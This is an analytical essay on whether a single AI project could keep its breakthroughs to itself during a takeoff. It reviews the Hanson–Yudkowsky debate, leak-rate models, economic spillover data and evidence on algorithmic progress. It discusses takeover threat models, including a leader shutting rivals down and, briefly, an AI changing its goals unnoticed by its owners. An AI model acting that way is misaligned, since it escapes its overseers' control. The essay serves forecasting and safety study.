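# Whether one AI project can keep its breakthroughs, and the capability gains they bring, to itself

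## The claim that one AI project could keep its breakthroughs to itself

A takeoff is a period in which artificial intelligence (AI) becomes more capable much faster than before, partly because AI systems do some of the work of improving AI. In a local takeoff, one project (any single organisation that builds advanced AI) gains far more capability than everyone else. In a distributed takeoff, many projects advance together because one project's improvements soon reach the others. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote of "local vs. global" takeoff in 2008 and of "local versus distributed" intelligence explosions in his 2013 technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

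The form a takeoff takes depends a good deal on how soon rivals learn what a project has discovered. If a project finds a much better way to build AI and its rivals have the same method within weeks, the whole field advances. But the gap may grow until nobody can close it if rivals go without the method for years while the project uses its better AI to find the next discovery.

The question in this form comes from a debate between Yudkowsky, the founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. They held it in late 2008, in a long series of posts on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. The institute later collected the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013); "foom" is the debaters' word for an AI that improves itself explosively. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would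 go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. They debated again in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street, on the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. The audience favoured Yudkowsky's side by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson's by 33 to 32 after it. Hanson discounted his win because, he said, contrarians usually win such debates.

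Hanson had opened the 2008 exchange with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, whose tools each help to improve the others. The company might sell a few minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements in-house to make its own toolmakers more productive. It emerges only when its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

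The closest real example Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools for building better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued that most tools need both a few key ideas, which he didn't think the team had missed, and "thousands of small insights" that build up across a large community of makers and users. He said no closed team could supply those insights. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart had the wrong sort of tool, because a mouse helps an engineer a little with some tasks but doesn't design a better mouse.

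### Cascades, cycles, insight and recursion

Yudkowsky discusses what the right sort of tool would be in several posts, especially *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), which classifies the ways steady effort can produce sudden jumps.

A cascade is a run of different advances in which each makes the next easier to reach, and no single step has to be large. Farming kept people in one place, which made trade regular. Regular trade led to records of debt, and those led to writing. Farming also produced surpluses and cities, which let some people spend their whole lives on one subject. Yudkowsky suspected that this specialised work did more for the growth of knowledge than the hundredfold rise in population that farming brought. He guessed that human intelligence arose in a similar way, through a string of changes that never began in chimpanzees.

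A cycle is a cascade that repeats the same step. In Enrico Fermi's nuclear pile of 1942, for example, the number of neutrons kept doubling once each fission caused, on average, slightly more than one further fission.

An insight is knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. Yudkowsky's example is calculus, which made a huge set of problems solvable at once. For contrast, he imagined creatures that evolve the ability to add five to a number, then to add six to odd numbers, and so on. They never arrive at addition in general because the special cases already cover nearly everything they meet. Insights can lead to other insights, but the same insight can't be repeated for further gains, so nobody can redo what Newton did and get a calculus twice as powerful.

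In recursive self-improvement, AI does the work that makes AI better, so gains lead to further gains. Yudkowsky argued that science and technology have built on themselves for centuries, while the human brain that does the inventing has stayed the same. An AI able to redesign itself could also improve the part that does the inventing.

Recursion alone may produce very little improvement, as Yudkowsky showed with the example of an optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code and makes them run faster. Suppose the compiler optimises its own code and becomes 20% faster, and the extra speed lets it find proportionally more improvements. The second pass brings the total gain to 24%, the third to 24.8%, and the total never exceeds 25%, because each gain is only a fifth as large as the one before. Growth sustains itself only if each gain leads to another at least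 as large. Yudkowsky expected an AI to pass that threshold by the time it could do AI research as well as its makers, and perhaps well before.

Yudkowsky ended the post on insight by claiming that programmers with insights into intelligence "may acquire discontinuous advantages over others who lack those insights", and that the AI's own progress would jump when it became able to do AI theory. The first claim depends on the others continuing to lack those insights. The history of calculus gives reason to doubt that they would. Newton left his version largely unpublished for years, and Gottfried Leibniz worked it out independently and published first. Yudkowsky also expected gains to stay within one project because projects with incompatible designs could hardly use one another's improvements, even if they wanted to trade them.

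### Hanson's case for small steps and wide spread

Hanson allowed that AI might bring very fast growth. In December 2008 he wrote that historical trends gave reason to watch for a transition within the next century, lasting several years, to a world growth rate a hundred or a thousand times the present one. He objected to the idea that one project would account for this growth, writing that "the real sticking point seems to be locality".

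Hanson divided an AI system into its architecture, or basic design, and its content, the many small, separable pieces that fill the design. If AI improves mainly as developers add content, and if they keep to common standards and share much of what they add, the whole AI sector can grow very quickly while no project gets far ahead of the rest. A project can break away only if architecture matters a great deal and big improvements to it come in quick succession. Hanson calculated that twenty deep insights, each making a system twice as effective, would multiply to a factor of about a million. He thought this far too little, because he estimated that an AI would have to grow by some twenty orders of magnitude to take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that two to six orders of magnitude would carry an AI from its critical point to advanced nanotechnology, with more growth to follow. A million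 is six orders of magnitude, so on Yudkowsky's figures twenty such insights would be enough for that stage. The two disagreed about how much growth a takeover needs and how often insights come.

Hanson also argued that the gains from an advance spread beyond whoever makes it. Firms that depend on one another for inputs share in the winner's gains, information leaks, and common standards help rivals use what leaks. He counted three great jumps in the growth rate, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and observed that each spread its gains more equally than the one before. He attributed this mainly to better flows of information. Latecomers to farming and industry could copy the pioneers and still do well, whereas chimpanzees could not copy humans. Yudkowsky preferred to compare self-improving AI with the origin of life and the origin of the human mind, where those left behind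 had no way to learn from the leader. Much of the disagreement over precedents is therefore about how well AI projects can learn from each other.

Hanson stated the position most compactly in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, April 2023). He argued that three things are rare: very lumpy advances (progress is lumpy when it comes in a few large steps instead of many small ones), techniques that improve abilities across the board, and "powerful techs that are long kept secret within one project". An advance with all three properties must be rarer still. He put the probability of the whole foom scenario at much less than 1%, but this is not an estimate for local takeoff alone, because the scenario also requires the AI to become an agent and radically change its goals without its owners noticing.

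The argument from three rarities is good, but it is weaker than it looks if the properties tend to occur together. If, for illustration, one advance in ten has each property and the properties are independent, one advance in a thousand has all three. If half of the very lumpy advances are also broad, the figure is one in two hundred. An insight in Yudkowsky's sense is broad by definition, so a large one has the first two properties. Such insights may still be very rare, but if a project has one, whether it can keep the gains to itself depends on the third property, secrecy.

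### Fast, sudden and local

People on both sides tend to treat three claims as one: that growth will be fast, that it will be sudden, and that it will be local. "Fast" refers to the rate of growth, "sudden" to how sharply it breaks with what came before, and so how much warning there is, and "local" to who gets the gains. When the debate appeared as a book, the economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2013), sided with Hanson that any superintelligence would come "in a gradual and decentralized manner", and not as a sudden foom with a dramatic first-mover advantage. His sentence treats whether growth is sudden and whether it is local as a single question.

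Growth in AI capability can be fast, sudden or concentrated in one project, and any of these can hold without the others. Suppose that a leading project doubles its capability every month and that nine rivals match each improvement one month late. After a year the leader is about 4,000 times as capable as when it started and the rivals about 2,000 times, so growth is extremely fast but the leader is ahead by only a factor of two. If instead one project doubles its capability only once a year while its rivals make no progress, growth is far slower, but after ten years the project is a thousand times ahead. Growth can also be sudden without being concentrated, since an insight that its discoverer publishes immediately could advance the whole field at once. In the 2023 essay Hanson said of the industrial revolution and the computer age that "fast" had not meant "lumpy". He made a similar point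 in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, where he doubted that AI would be lumpy enough to arrive without much warning.

Both debaters knew that they disagreed about how local growth would be, rather than how fast. At the end of the 2011 debate, Hanson agreed that growth could be very quick on a world scale and asked, "how local will it be?" Yudkowsky's argument worked as well with a two-year takeoff as with a one-week one. The two then argued about how long an organisation can keep a secret. Hanson said that if the AI were visible after one year, the world would have a year in which to destroy it, and Yudkowsky replied that keeping security for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of".

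Yudkowsky also did not think that a distributed takeoff would be safe. He told Hanson that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not race ahead of each other than to argue that AIs as a group will not race ahead of humans. Whether one project can keep its gains to itself determines how power is divided among AI projects, but not how everyone else fares.

The independent evaluator METR examined the AI company Anthropic from the inside and found that its models were improving at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. AI's own contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the speed-up, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), which gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. This is evidence of fast growth and some recursion, but on its own it doesn't show whether Anthropic can keep its gains to itself,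 because rivals may be speeding up too. The redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) are more relevant. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". So at least one leading developer believes it has knowledge that its rivals lack and could use. An outsider cannot tell from the redactions how much that knowledge is worth or how long rivals will lack it.

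### What a local gain depends on

Hanson wrote the clearest account of the local scenario in 2011, in order to reject it. In this scenario, a team finds a powerful insight into thinking in general and builds an AI around it. The AI then looks for other such insights more efficiently than all the other teams put together, even though those teams share their results. It rebuilds itself around the next insight and repeats the process until it can learn faster than the rest of the world. Hanson added that the speed of silicon and the ease of editing software would not give the project a lead, since every competing team has them too.

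The claim depends on several conditions, and if any of them fails, rivals can catch up. The project must first have a very valuable insight, or several smaller ones close together. Rivals must not find the same thing independently in the meantime. The project must also keep it from them, even though it may publish papers, sell products that outsiders can study, and lose employees who remember how the work was done. It must choose to use the advance in-house rather than sell or license it, or else sell it in a form that does not teach the buyer how to match it. It needs enough computing power and other supplies to exploit what it knows, and its suppliers may serve its competitors too. Finally, its private gains must produce the next advance before the last one has spread.

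## How a lead widens or closes when ideas leak

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky asks why the world's leading economy is not vastly ahead of the runner-up, since its lead should keep widening if knowledge compounds. His answer is that knowledge crosses borders, and a country that is behind can import others' discoveries with much less effort than it took to make them. He compared China, whose economy was then growing by about 8% a year, with Australia, at about 3%. On his account, China grew faster because it still had a lot of existing knowledge to import, and Australia's slower growth doesn't show that research had stopped producing gains.

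Early humans moved further ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. Better brains may have made further improvements to brains more worthwhile, but Yudkowsky argued that even this feedback would not have put humans far ahead if the genes had kept spreading to chimpanzees. Viruses occasionally carry a gene from one species to another, but as far as anyone knows, they carried almost none between these two.

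The two histories differ in the leak rate, the share of the remaining gap that a follower closes per unit of time by learning from the leader. It was zero for chimpanzees and is often high for nations, though Yudkowsky noted that countries whose laws keep out foreign capital can stay poor indefinitely. AI projects presumably fall somewhere in between. A simple model illustrates how fast ideas have to leak to keep a lead from widening. It treats capability as a single number, uses invented inputs, and leaves out money and computing power.

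### A fixed delay

Suppose a follower matches everything the leader does after a fixed imitation lag of L months, and the leader's capability doubles every D months. During that lag the leader's capability doubles L/D times, so the leader is always 2^(L/D) times as capable as the follower.

If capability doubles every eight months and the follower lags by four months, the leader is half a doubling ahead, or 1.41 times as capable. If capability starts to double every month and the lag stays at four months, the leader becomes 16 times as capable. The follower copies as quickly as before, but the leader makes much more progress in those four months. To bring the ratio back to 1.41, the follower would have to cut its lag to half a month.

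If the doubling time halves and the lag stays the same, the ratio between the leader and its followers is squared. If a whole field sped up as much as METR found that Anthropic had, and followers stayed four months behind, a ratio of 1.41 would become 2.

The size of a lead therefore depends on how fast capability is growing as well as on the lag in months. In Yudkowsky's most local scenario, the nearest competitor is only seven days behind, but a late spike in capability puts the leader far enough ahead to shut its rivals down. For a seven-day lag to amount to a thousandfold lead, capability would have to double about every 17 hours. Yudkowsky also described a case that he called too extreme to be plausible, in which a simple trick gives its finder superintelligence within five seconds. No rival would find the same trick in that time, so the first finder would win almost regardless of anything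 else.

### A leak that depends on the gap

With a fixed lag, the follower eventually gets everything the leader discovers. In a more realistic model, the follower also does some research of its own, and it learns more from the leader when the gap between them is larger. Call the leader's capability A and the follower's B. The leader's capability grows by gA a year. The follower's grows by gB a year from its own research plus λ(A − B) a year from copying, where λ is the leak rate. If the leader stopped improving and the follower did no research, a leak rate of 2 a year would halve the gap in about four months.

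While the two projects are close together there is little to copy, and the leader's faster research widens the gap. The wider the gap gets, the more the follower gains from copying. In proportion to its size, copying adds λ(A/B − 1) to the follower's growth rate. The ratio stops rising once this equals the leader's growth advantage, gA − gB, so it settles at

A/B = 1 + (gA − gB)/λ.

With a leak rate of 2 a year, the ratio settles at 1.25 if the growth advantage is 0.5 a year and at 6 if the advantage is 10. Without any leak, the smaller advantage would widen the lead by about 65% in a year and the larger one by a factor of about 22,000, so even a modest leak greatly limits how much the lead grows. If the leak rate rose twentyfold along with the growth advantage, the ratio would still settle at 1.25.

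Someone who only timed how long the follower took to match each result would hardly notice that the leader had gone from slightly ahead to far ahead. If the follower's own research grows at a rate of 1 a year, it is about 1.8 months behind the leader when the ratio is 1.25 and about 2 months behind when the ratio is 6.

This version of the model favors followers, because it lets a project that is very far behind absorb new knowledge at an enormous rate. Suppose instead that copying closes a fixed share of the gap measured in doublings. The ratio then settles at e^((gA − gB)/λ), where e is about 2.72. The growth advantage of 0.5 gives 1.28, almost the same as before, but the advantage of 10 gives 148 instead of 6. The choice between the two versions doesn't matter when growth is slow, but it matters more than anything else in the model when growth is very fast. Which version fits better depends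 on how much a follower can take in at once, which economists call absorptive capacity. Firms build it by doing their own research.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying agreements to restrain AI, models a leak of this general kind to calculate how long a leader stays ahead if it halts. The follower's speed is its own rate of progress plus an amount proportional to the gap. As the gap closes there is less left to learn, so the follower slows down and catching up takes longer than the original lead. The paper adopts figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which proposed a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of roughly twelve. If the follower's own rate of progress stays constant, taking twelve months to close a six-month lead implies that about four fifths of its initial speed came from the leader. The paper's calibration lets speeds change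 over time, so it does not give the same share. Either way, the share is inferred from a model and has not been observed directly.

### When capability speeds up research

So far, the leader's growth advantage has been an assumption. With recursive self-improvement, a lead alone would produce this advantage, because the leader's better AI would also be better at AI research.

Suppose a project's growth rate, g, is proportional to its capability to the power β. Doubling capability then doubles the growth rate if β is 1, multiplies it by about 1.4 if β is 0.5, and leaves it unchanged if β is zero. If one project is 1% ahead of another that is otherwise identical, its growth rate is about β% higher, which widens the lead by βg times 1% a year. The leak narrows the lead by λ times 1% a year. A small lead therefore widens if βg is greater than λ and closes if it is smaller.

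With a leak rate of 2 a year and β at 0.5, the tipping point is a growth rate of 4 a year, or a doubling about every two months. Two projects could stay close for years, with each small lead closing again, until growth passed that rate and one pulled ahead. This could happen without either project doing anything unusual or finding anything the other had missed. Close competition before the tipping point would therefore be a poor guide to what came after it.

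The leader's growth advantage can't exceed its own growth rate, g, so in the first version of the leak the ratio can't keep rising beyond 1 + g/λ, where λ is the leak rate. But g is itself rising, and this ceiling rises with it unless λ keeps pace.

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, an essay for the research group Forethought, Davidson (2025) applies the same reasoning to countries. He argues that economic growth may keep accelerating after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all human intellectual work. If every country follows this path, an early lead keeps growing until the leader produces more than 99% of the world's output. Davidson considers several objections and finds one fairly convincing, that the countries behind might keep up by copying technology.

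In the fixed-delay model, the ratio between leader and follower depends only on L/D, and in the leak model it depends only on the growth advantage divided by the leak rate. If every process runs ten times faster, the ratio therefore stays the same. It grows only if invention speeds up more than copying does.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Davidson's essay argued that copying will fall behind because "ordinary human leaking and spying and tech diffusion happens at ordinary human pace". The commenter also expected a country deep in an intelligence explosion to become much harder to hack, so the leak rate would fall as growth rose. On this view, if nobody attacked or blockaded it, even a small nation could definitely outgrow the world with a head start of years, and might be able to with a head start of months.

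Faster AI research would probably speed up some kinds of copying but not others. Engineers would not change jobs any sooner, for example. But much of what a follower does is research: reading what the leader has published, guessing how a result was achieved and testing the guesses. A follower with good AI could do all of that faster too, though its AI would be worse than the leader's, and it would have fewer clues if the leader published less.

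### How fast knowledge spreads between firms

The wider economy gives some idea of normal leak rates. The economist Edwin Mansfield reported on 100 American firms in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). On average, rivals knew about a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months. Detailed information about how a new product or process worked generally leaked out within about a year.

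Mansfield drew his firms at random from heavy spenders on research in thirteen manufacturing industries. *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System* (Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen, 2021) describes that sample and reports how 423 research-performing firms in Flanders answered closely related questions in 2014. In the Flemish survey, 65% of firms said that important research decisions had leaked to competitors, and 46% said that competitors had imitated their products or processes in the past ten years. Among firms that could say how long it took, the average was 14.9 months for a leak (82 firms) and 19.0 months from a product's launch to its imitation (97 firms).

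Leaks were about as slow in this survey as in Mansfield's, even though email, the web and cheap computing had arrived in between. The comparison is rough, since the Flemish firms had only 46 employees on average and found the question about timing hard to answer. Still, it is some evidence that copying doesn't automatically speed up when information becomes easier to move.

A rival that learns of an advance may still not match it. In the Flemish data, a leak raised the chance of later imitation by about 17 percentage points, a substantial but far from decisive effect. A 1981 study of 48 product innovations by Mansfield and colleagues found that rivals had imitated about 60% of the patented ones within four years. The more a Flemish firm concentrated on basic research, rather than applied research and development, the less often others imitated it. Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen had expected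 this because basic results take more prior knowledge to interpret and apply. A deep insight into intelligence would be closer to basic research than to a new product feature, so a follower might be slower to use it.

Ideas appear to spread more slowly when measured by citations. In *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006) found that the most common delay before one firm's work cites another's averages 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These figures probably overstate how long a firm takes to learn from another, because a citation appears only after the second firm has done and written up its own work.

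Economists have also measured spillovers, the benefits that one organisation gets from another's research without paying its full cost. Spillovers are hard to isolate because a firm's research helps others that use similar technology but takes business from those that sell similar products. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects in data on American firms by measuring how much the firms' patents overlapped across fields of technology and how much their sales overlapped across industries. To identify cause and effect, they used changes in research spending that resulted from changes in federal and state tax incentives. The technology benefits outweighed the lost business, and the return on research to society was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for it.

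Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, repeated the analysis with 1,985 firms and data up to 2015. They estimated that an extra dollar of research had a social return of 57.7% and a private return of 13.6%, so firms captured less than a quarter of the value they created. The size of the spillovers is less certain than their existence, because the estimated benefit of technology spillovers to firms' market value fell by two thirds when they used the tax incentives to isolate cause and effect.

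Large spillovers fit Hanson's view that the gains from an advance spread widely. But these returns measure how much others gain in total, not how soon they gain or whether the gains go to the leader's closest competitors. A firm can lose three quarters of the value of its research to companies in other markets and still stay ahead of its direct rivals.

Bloom and colleagues also found lower social returns to research by smaller firms, which work more in technological niches. An AI project whose design resembles nobody else's would be in such a niche. Open-source chess programs had progressed faster by sharing algorithmic improvements, which made Yudkowsky less sure that AI designs would stay so incompatible and helped persuade him that a distributed takeoff was "not completely unthinkable".

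### Putting these figures into the model

If each piece of knowledge is equally likely to leak in any month, the leak rate is one divided by the average time to leak. Mansfield's figure of about a year for technical details gives a leak rate of about 1 a year. The 19 months that Flemish firms reported for imitation gives a rate of 0.63 a year. Both are slower than the rate in the examples above, which is 2 a year, or an average of six months to leak.

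| Average time to leak | Ratio at a growth advantage of 0.5 | Ratio at a growth advantage of 10 | Small leads widen if capability doubles faster than every (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.25 | 6 | 2.1 months |
| 12 months | 1.5 | 11 | 4.2 months |
| 19 months | 1.8 | 17 | 6.6 months |

The true leak rates in these industries are probably even lower, because the Flemish averages cover only firms that had a leak or an imitator and could date it. More than half of all the firms had seen no imitation in ten years.

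In most industries a lag of this length does little harm to those behind, because firms improve slowly. If productivity doubles every twenty years, the leader is about 6% more productive than a follower 19 months behind. If capability doubles every eight months, the leader is about five times as capable as a follower 19 months behind.

Lags between AI developers may well be shorter than a year, because software, unlike manufacturing, needs no new factory, and many developers have published their methods or sold access to their models. But some lag would remain even without secrecy. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a developer who instantly understood a rival's method would still have to train a new model with it, which might take three months. If capability doubled every eight months, that delay would leave the follower behind by a factor of 1.3. If it doubled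 every month, the factor would be 8, unless training runs became shorter too.

AI projects also differ in computing power, not just in knowledge. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and Epoch AI doubts that copied ideas can make up for a tenfold difference. In the model, a follower that copies eventually catches up with a leader that has stopped advancing. In practice, copying could take the follower only as far as its own hardware allowed, and the rest of the gap would remain however fast ideas leaked.

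In the model, knowledge also flows only from the leader to the follower. Epoch AI observes that developers with a lot of computing power also copy those with less, especially when those developers release their models openly, and that researchers move in both directions. A leader that collects everyone else's ideas while giving away few of its own has a larger growth advantage than its own research alone would give it.

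The leader may also depend on the flow of ideas between rivals. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models research as a network with a reproduction number, where a value above one means that advances sustain further advances. In its scenario of global competition, each bloc alone is below one, and only the transfer of advances between the leading blocs raises the network's value to about 1.15. A bloc that sealed itself off would keep its discoveries, but its research would no longer sustain itself. The scenario isolates mechanisms and does not estimate how real institutions behave, but it makes precise Hanson's objection to UberTool, that a closed project can break away only if its own research is enough to keep the process going.

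Whether any project has reached that point depends on how much its AI adds to its research. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that frontier companies were speeding up their own work with their best models to a degree that was perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing. It expected this to change within a few years, and warned that the gap in capability could then widen even if the gap in computing power did not. METR's November assessment of Anthropic suggests the change has already begun.

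## How much a single insight is worth

If only one project knows a method that makes training AI 20% cheaper, a rival can make up the difference by buying slightly more computing power. If the method makes training a hundred times cheaper, a rival without it may need years to catch up. How far a takeoff can be confined to one project therefore depends partly on how much difference a single insight makes.

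### Hanson's argument from lumpiness

Hanson expects nearly all AI insights to be small. In a blog post written about a decade after the 2008 debate, he argued that one team could jump far ahead only if AI progress depended unusually heavily on a few large advances. Researchers who study innovation have found that most of its value comes from many small advances, and he thought the same had been true so far of computer science and AI. He allowed that nuclear weapons and the origin of humans were exceptions.

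In his interview with AI Impacts, Hanson gave the example of locomotives. The performance of the best locomotive has risen fairly smoothly since about 1800, and the biggest jumps make up a small fraction of the total rise. Even the benefits of big ideas arrive gradually, because big ideas depend on many small ones, as he had argued about Engelbart's tools.

Older AI programs mostly fit this picture. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) summarises a 2013 study by Katja Grace of several decades of progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Grace found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much as better hardware, mostly in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve.

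The evidence from the board game Arimaa is more mixed. A reader's comment under *How Different AGI Software*, an earlier post by Hanson, breaks down a year of improvements to the program that beat the human champion. The program gained about 400 points on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players. Two changes added about 80 points each, together some 40% of the gain, while a few added 25 to 35 and many added less.

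Hanson argued in the post that single innovations matter less to broad systems than to narrow ones. One new technique can transform a washing machine or a Go program, but it barely changes the output of a nation, which combines the work of many firms. He thought an AI able to do nearly all the mental work in an economy would be more like a nation than a product.

This assumes that a broad AI has many separate parts. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson quotes the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who said that in deep learning, a single system trained on a whole task does better than one that engineers have split into parts. Hanson answered that systems of much larger scope would need much more internal structure. So far Shah looks closer to the truth, because the same language model can write software, translate and do mathematics. A better way of training it can therefore improve all of these at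 once.

### The citation test

Hanson also described evidence that could change his mind. He reasoned that if machine learning advanced in larger jumps than other fields, its citations should be more concentrated on a few papers. A paper in *Science* had shown that citations are distributed across papers in almost the same way in most disciplines, once each paper's count is divided by the average for its discipline and year. Hanson expected recent machine learning to fit this pattern too, and so to advance in jumps about as large as those in other fields.

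Hanson soon added the caveat that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size. Suppose the best paper of the year is worth twice as much as the runner-up in one field and a thousand times as much in another. If researchers cite papers according to rank, both fields can have the same citation curve. Hanson thought such a difference in lumpiness between fields would be surprising and wanted clear evidence of it. He suggested that data on the value of patents might be more relevant.

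The caveat seems more serious than he allowed. The *Science* paper attributes the shared curve partly to researchers' tendency to cite papers that are already widely cited. That habit could produce similar curves in fields whose advances differ greatly in size. Because the citation curve is nearly the same for every discipline, it is a poor way to find out which ones are lumpy.

### AlphaGo Zero

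Yudkowsky's counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that the AI company DeepMind announced in October 2017. Earlier versions had learned from expert games and used separate neural networks to suggest moves and to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero had a single network, used no human games, and was superhuman after three days of playing against itself.

Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge and specialised components to matter more than architecture. Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that this view should have ruled out AlphaGo Zero's success. DeepMind discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, simplified the architecture and got a stronger player. In about two years, Go programs had gone from having no serious chance against professionals to being far better than them, without any recursive self-improvement.

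Hanson replied that one big research gain should hardly change anyone's estimate of how the sizes of gains are distributed, just as one big earthquake hardly changes the estimate for earthquake sizes. Two big gains in a row would be stronger evidence. He also pointed out that computer science already has many simple tools, such as sorting and linear regression, that beat people at some task, and he saw no reason to think that one more would be the last that general AI needed.

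Hanson is right about the statistics, especially since Yudkowsky chose the example because it was striking. Go, unlike most work, also has fixed rules and lets a program practise without limit. Still, AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a simple design can sometimes replace much accumulated knowledge. It is weaker evidence that one project can keep such a gain to itself. Yudkowsky suggested that others couldn't easily build the same program because Google had special chips, DeepMind had rare expertise, or both. Neither of these is a secret insight, and DeepMind published the method.

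### Small parts that do nothing until they are all in place

A reader of Hanson's post raised a different objection, citing the first atomic bomb. Many small improvements went into the bomb, and each added nothing to the explosive yield on its own, but together they raised it from zero to 22 kilotons. The final result can therefore arrive in one jump even if every insight behind it is small.

Yudkowsky made a similar point in a 2021 discussion of takeoff speeds with Christiano, an AI researcher who expects more gradual progress. An hour before the first nuclear pile became critical, it was almost critical but produced little power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not aircraft that flew 80% slower.

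This weakens any argument that infers the size of jumps in capability from the size of individual insights. It does less to show that a jump would be confined to one project. If most of the parts are public, several projects may be one part short at the same time, and the first to finish will be ahead only until another finds the missing part. A threshold gives a long lead when one project has several parts that its rivals lack.

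### Byrnes's case for a very small amount of research

In *Foom & Doom 1*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) describes an insight that would be far larger than any in Hanson's data. He thinks large language models (LLMs), the systems behind current chatbots, lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that the human brain has. One brain design, small enough to fit in the genome, allowed people to invent farming, science and rockets, though none of these had much to do with survival on the African savannah. If researchers found a comparable algorithm, Byrnes expects they could train a human-level AI from scratch on something like one consumer graphics card.

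He guesses that it would take only about 0 to 30 person-years of research to turn a version that seems irrelevant into superintelligence. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast in whose scenario the same step takes millions of person-years. Thirty people could do 30 person-years of work in one year, about as long as technical details took to leak out of the firms that Mansfield studied. A team could therefore finish before its rivals had learned much, even with ordinary secrecy.

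Byrnes's number is so low because of how he thinks the new AI would learn. LLMs begin by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but, in his view, limits how far they can go. With an AI that builds its own understanding, most of the problem of intelligence would have to be solved before it did anything impressive, and little work would remain after that. He compares it to AlphaZero, a game-playing program related to AlphaGo Zero. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it strongly superhuman takes very little more. He expects a sharp, local takeoff even without recursive self-improvement.

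Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that a weaker and less efficient version would come first. He thought it would probably need a huge amount of computing power, and that developers could combine it with LLMs. He expected someone to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also argued that something with a simple core can still take a lot of research, since a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern LLMs work, yet they took many years to develop.

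Another commenter argued that evolution can only build on changes that are useful on their own, so the brain's algorithm might consist of, say, twenty separate innovations. Finding a few of them might produce a weak general AI, with much work still to do. The commenter conceded that one of the twenty could still provide most of the value. Someone else replied that engineers copying a finished design needn't follow the order in which it evolved, so nothing might work until they added the last part. Byrnes accepted that weaker versions would exist, but said they would do nothing LLMs couldn't already do until the work was almost finished.

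One commenter put the chance of a small team suddenly reaching superintelligence in this way at about 3%. To count, this had to take less than two weeks, use fewer than 32 top-end AI chips or their equivalent, and happen before any larger group had powerful AI. The commenter gave about a 10% chance that a sudden jump worth at least two years of overall AI progress would come before AI could fully automate AI research. These are personal guesses, but they show that someone can reject Byrnes's scenario and still take large insights seriously.

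Byrnes expected people to find the new algorithm, using LLMs as ordinary research tools. He noted that a simple idea can go undiscovered for a long time, and gave the example of wheeled suitcases, which people could have invented many years earlier. If AI does more of the searching than he expected, the projects with the strongest AI are more likely than an obscure team to find the algorithm first.

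Low cost would also make a lead easy to lose. Byrnes thinks that once people knew how to build such an AI, tens of thousands of groups could train one. A small team would stay ahead only if it reached superintelligence before others learned the method.

### Where the gains in language models came from

Language models provide a more direct test of how large insights are. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They measured each improvement by how many times more computing power the old method needed to reach the same performance.

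The team took a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, and replaced its components one at a time with older alternatives. Most of the newer components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, they would make the modern Transformer 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, the older type of network it replaced, but the measured figure was 7.9.

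They then trained both types of network at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. They extrapolated a gain of about 77-fold at the computing power of 2017 and 352-fold at that of 2023. Correcting how developers divide computing power between model size and training data added a further factor of 3.7. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain the team could reconstruct, and the Transformer alone accounts for 72%. These percentages use a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

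No model in the experiments had more than 29 million parameters, which is small for such a large extrapolation. The exact factors depend heavily on how well LSTMs would have scaled, but the two changes still provided most of the gain when the team varied the difference in scaling by 25%.

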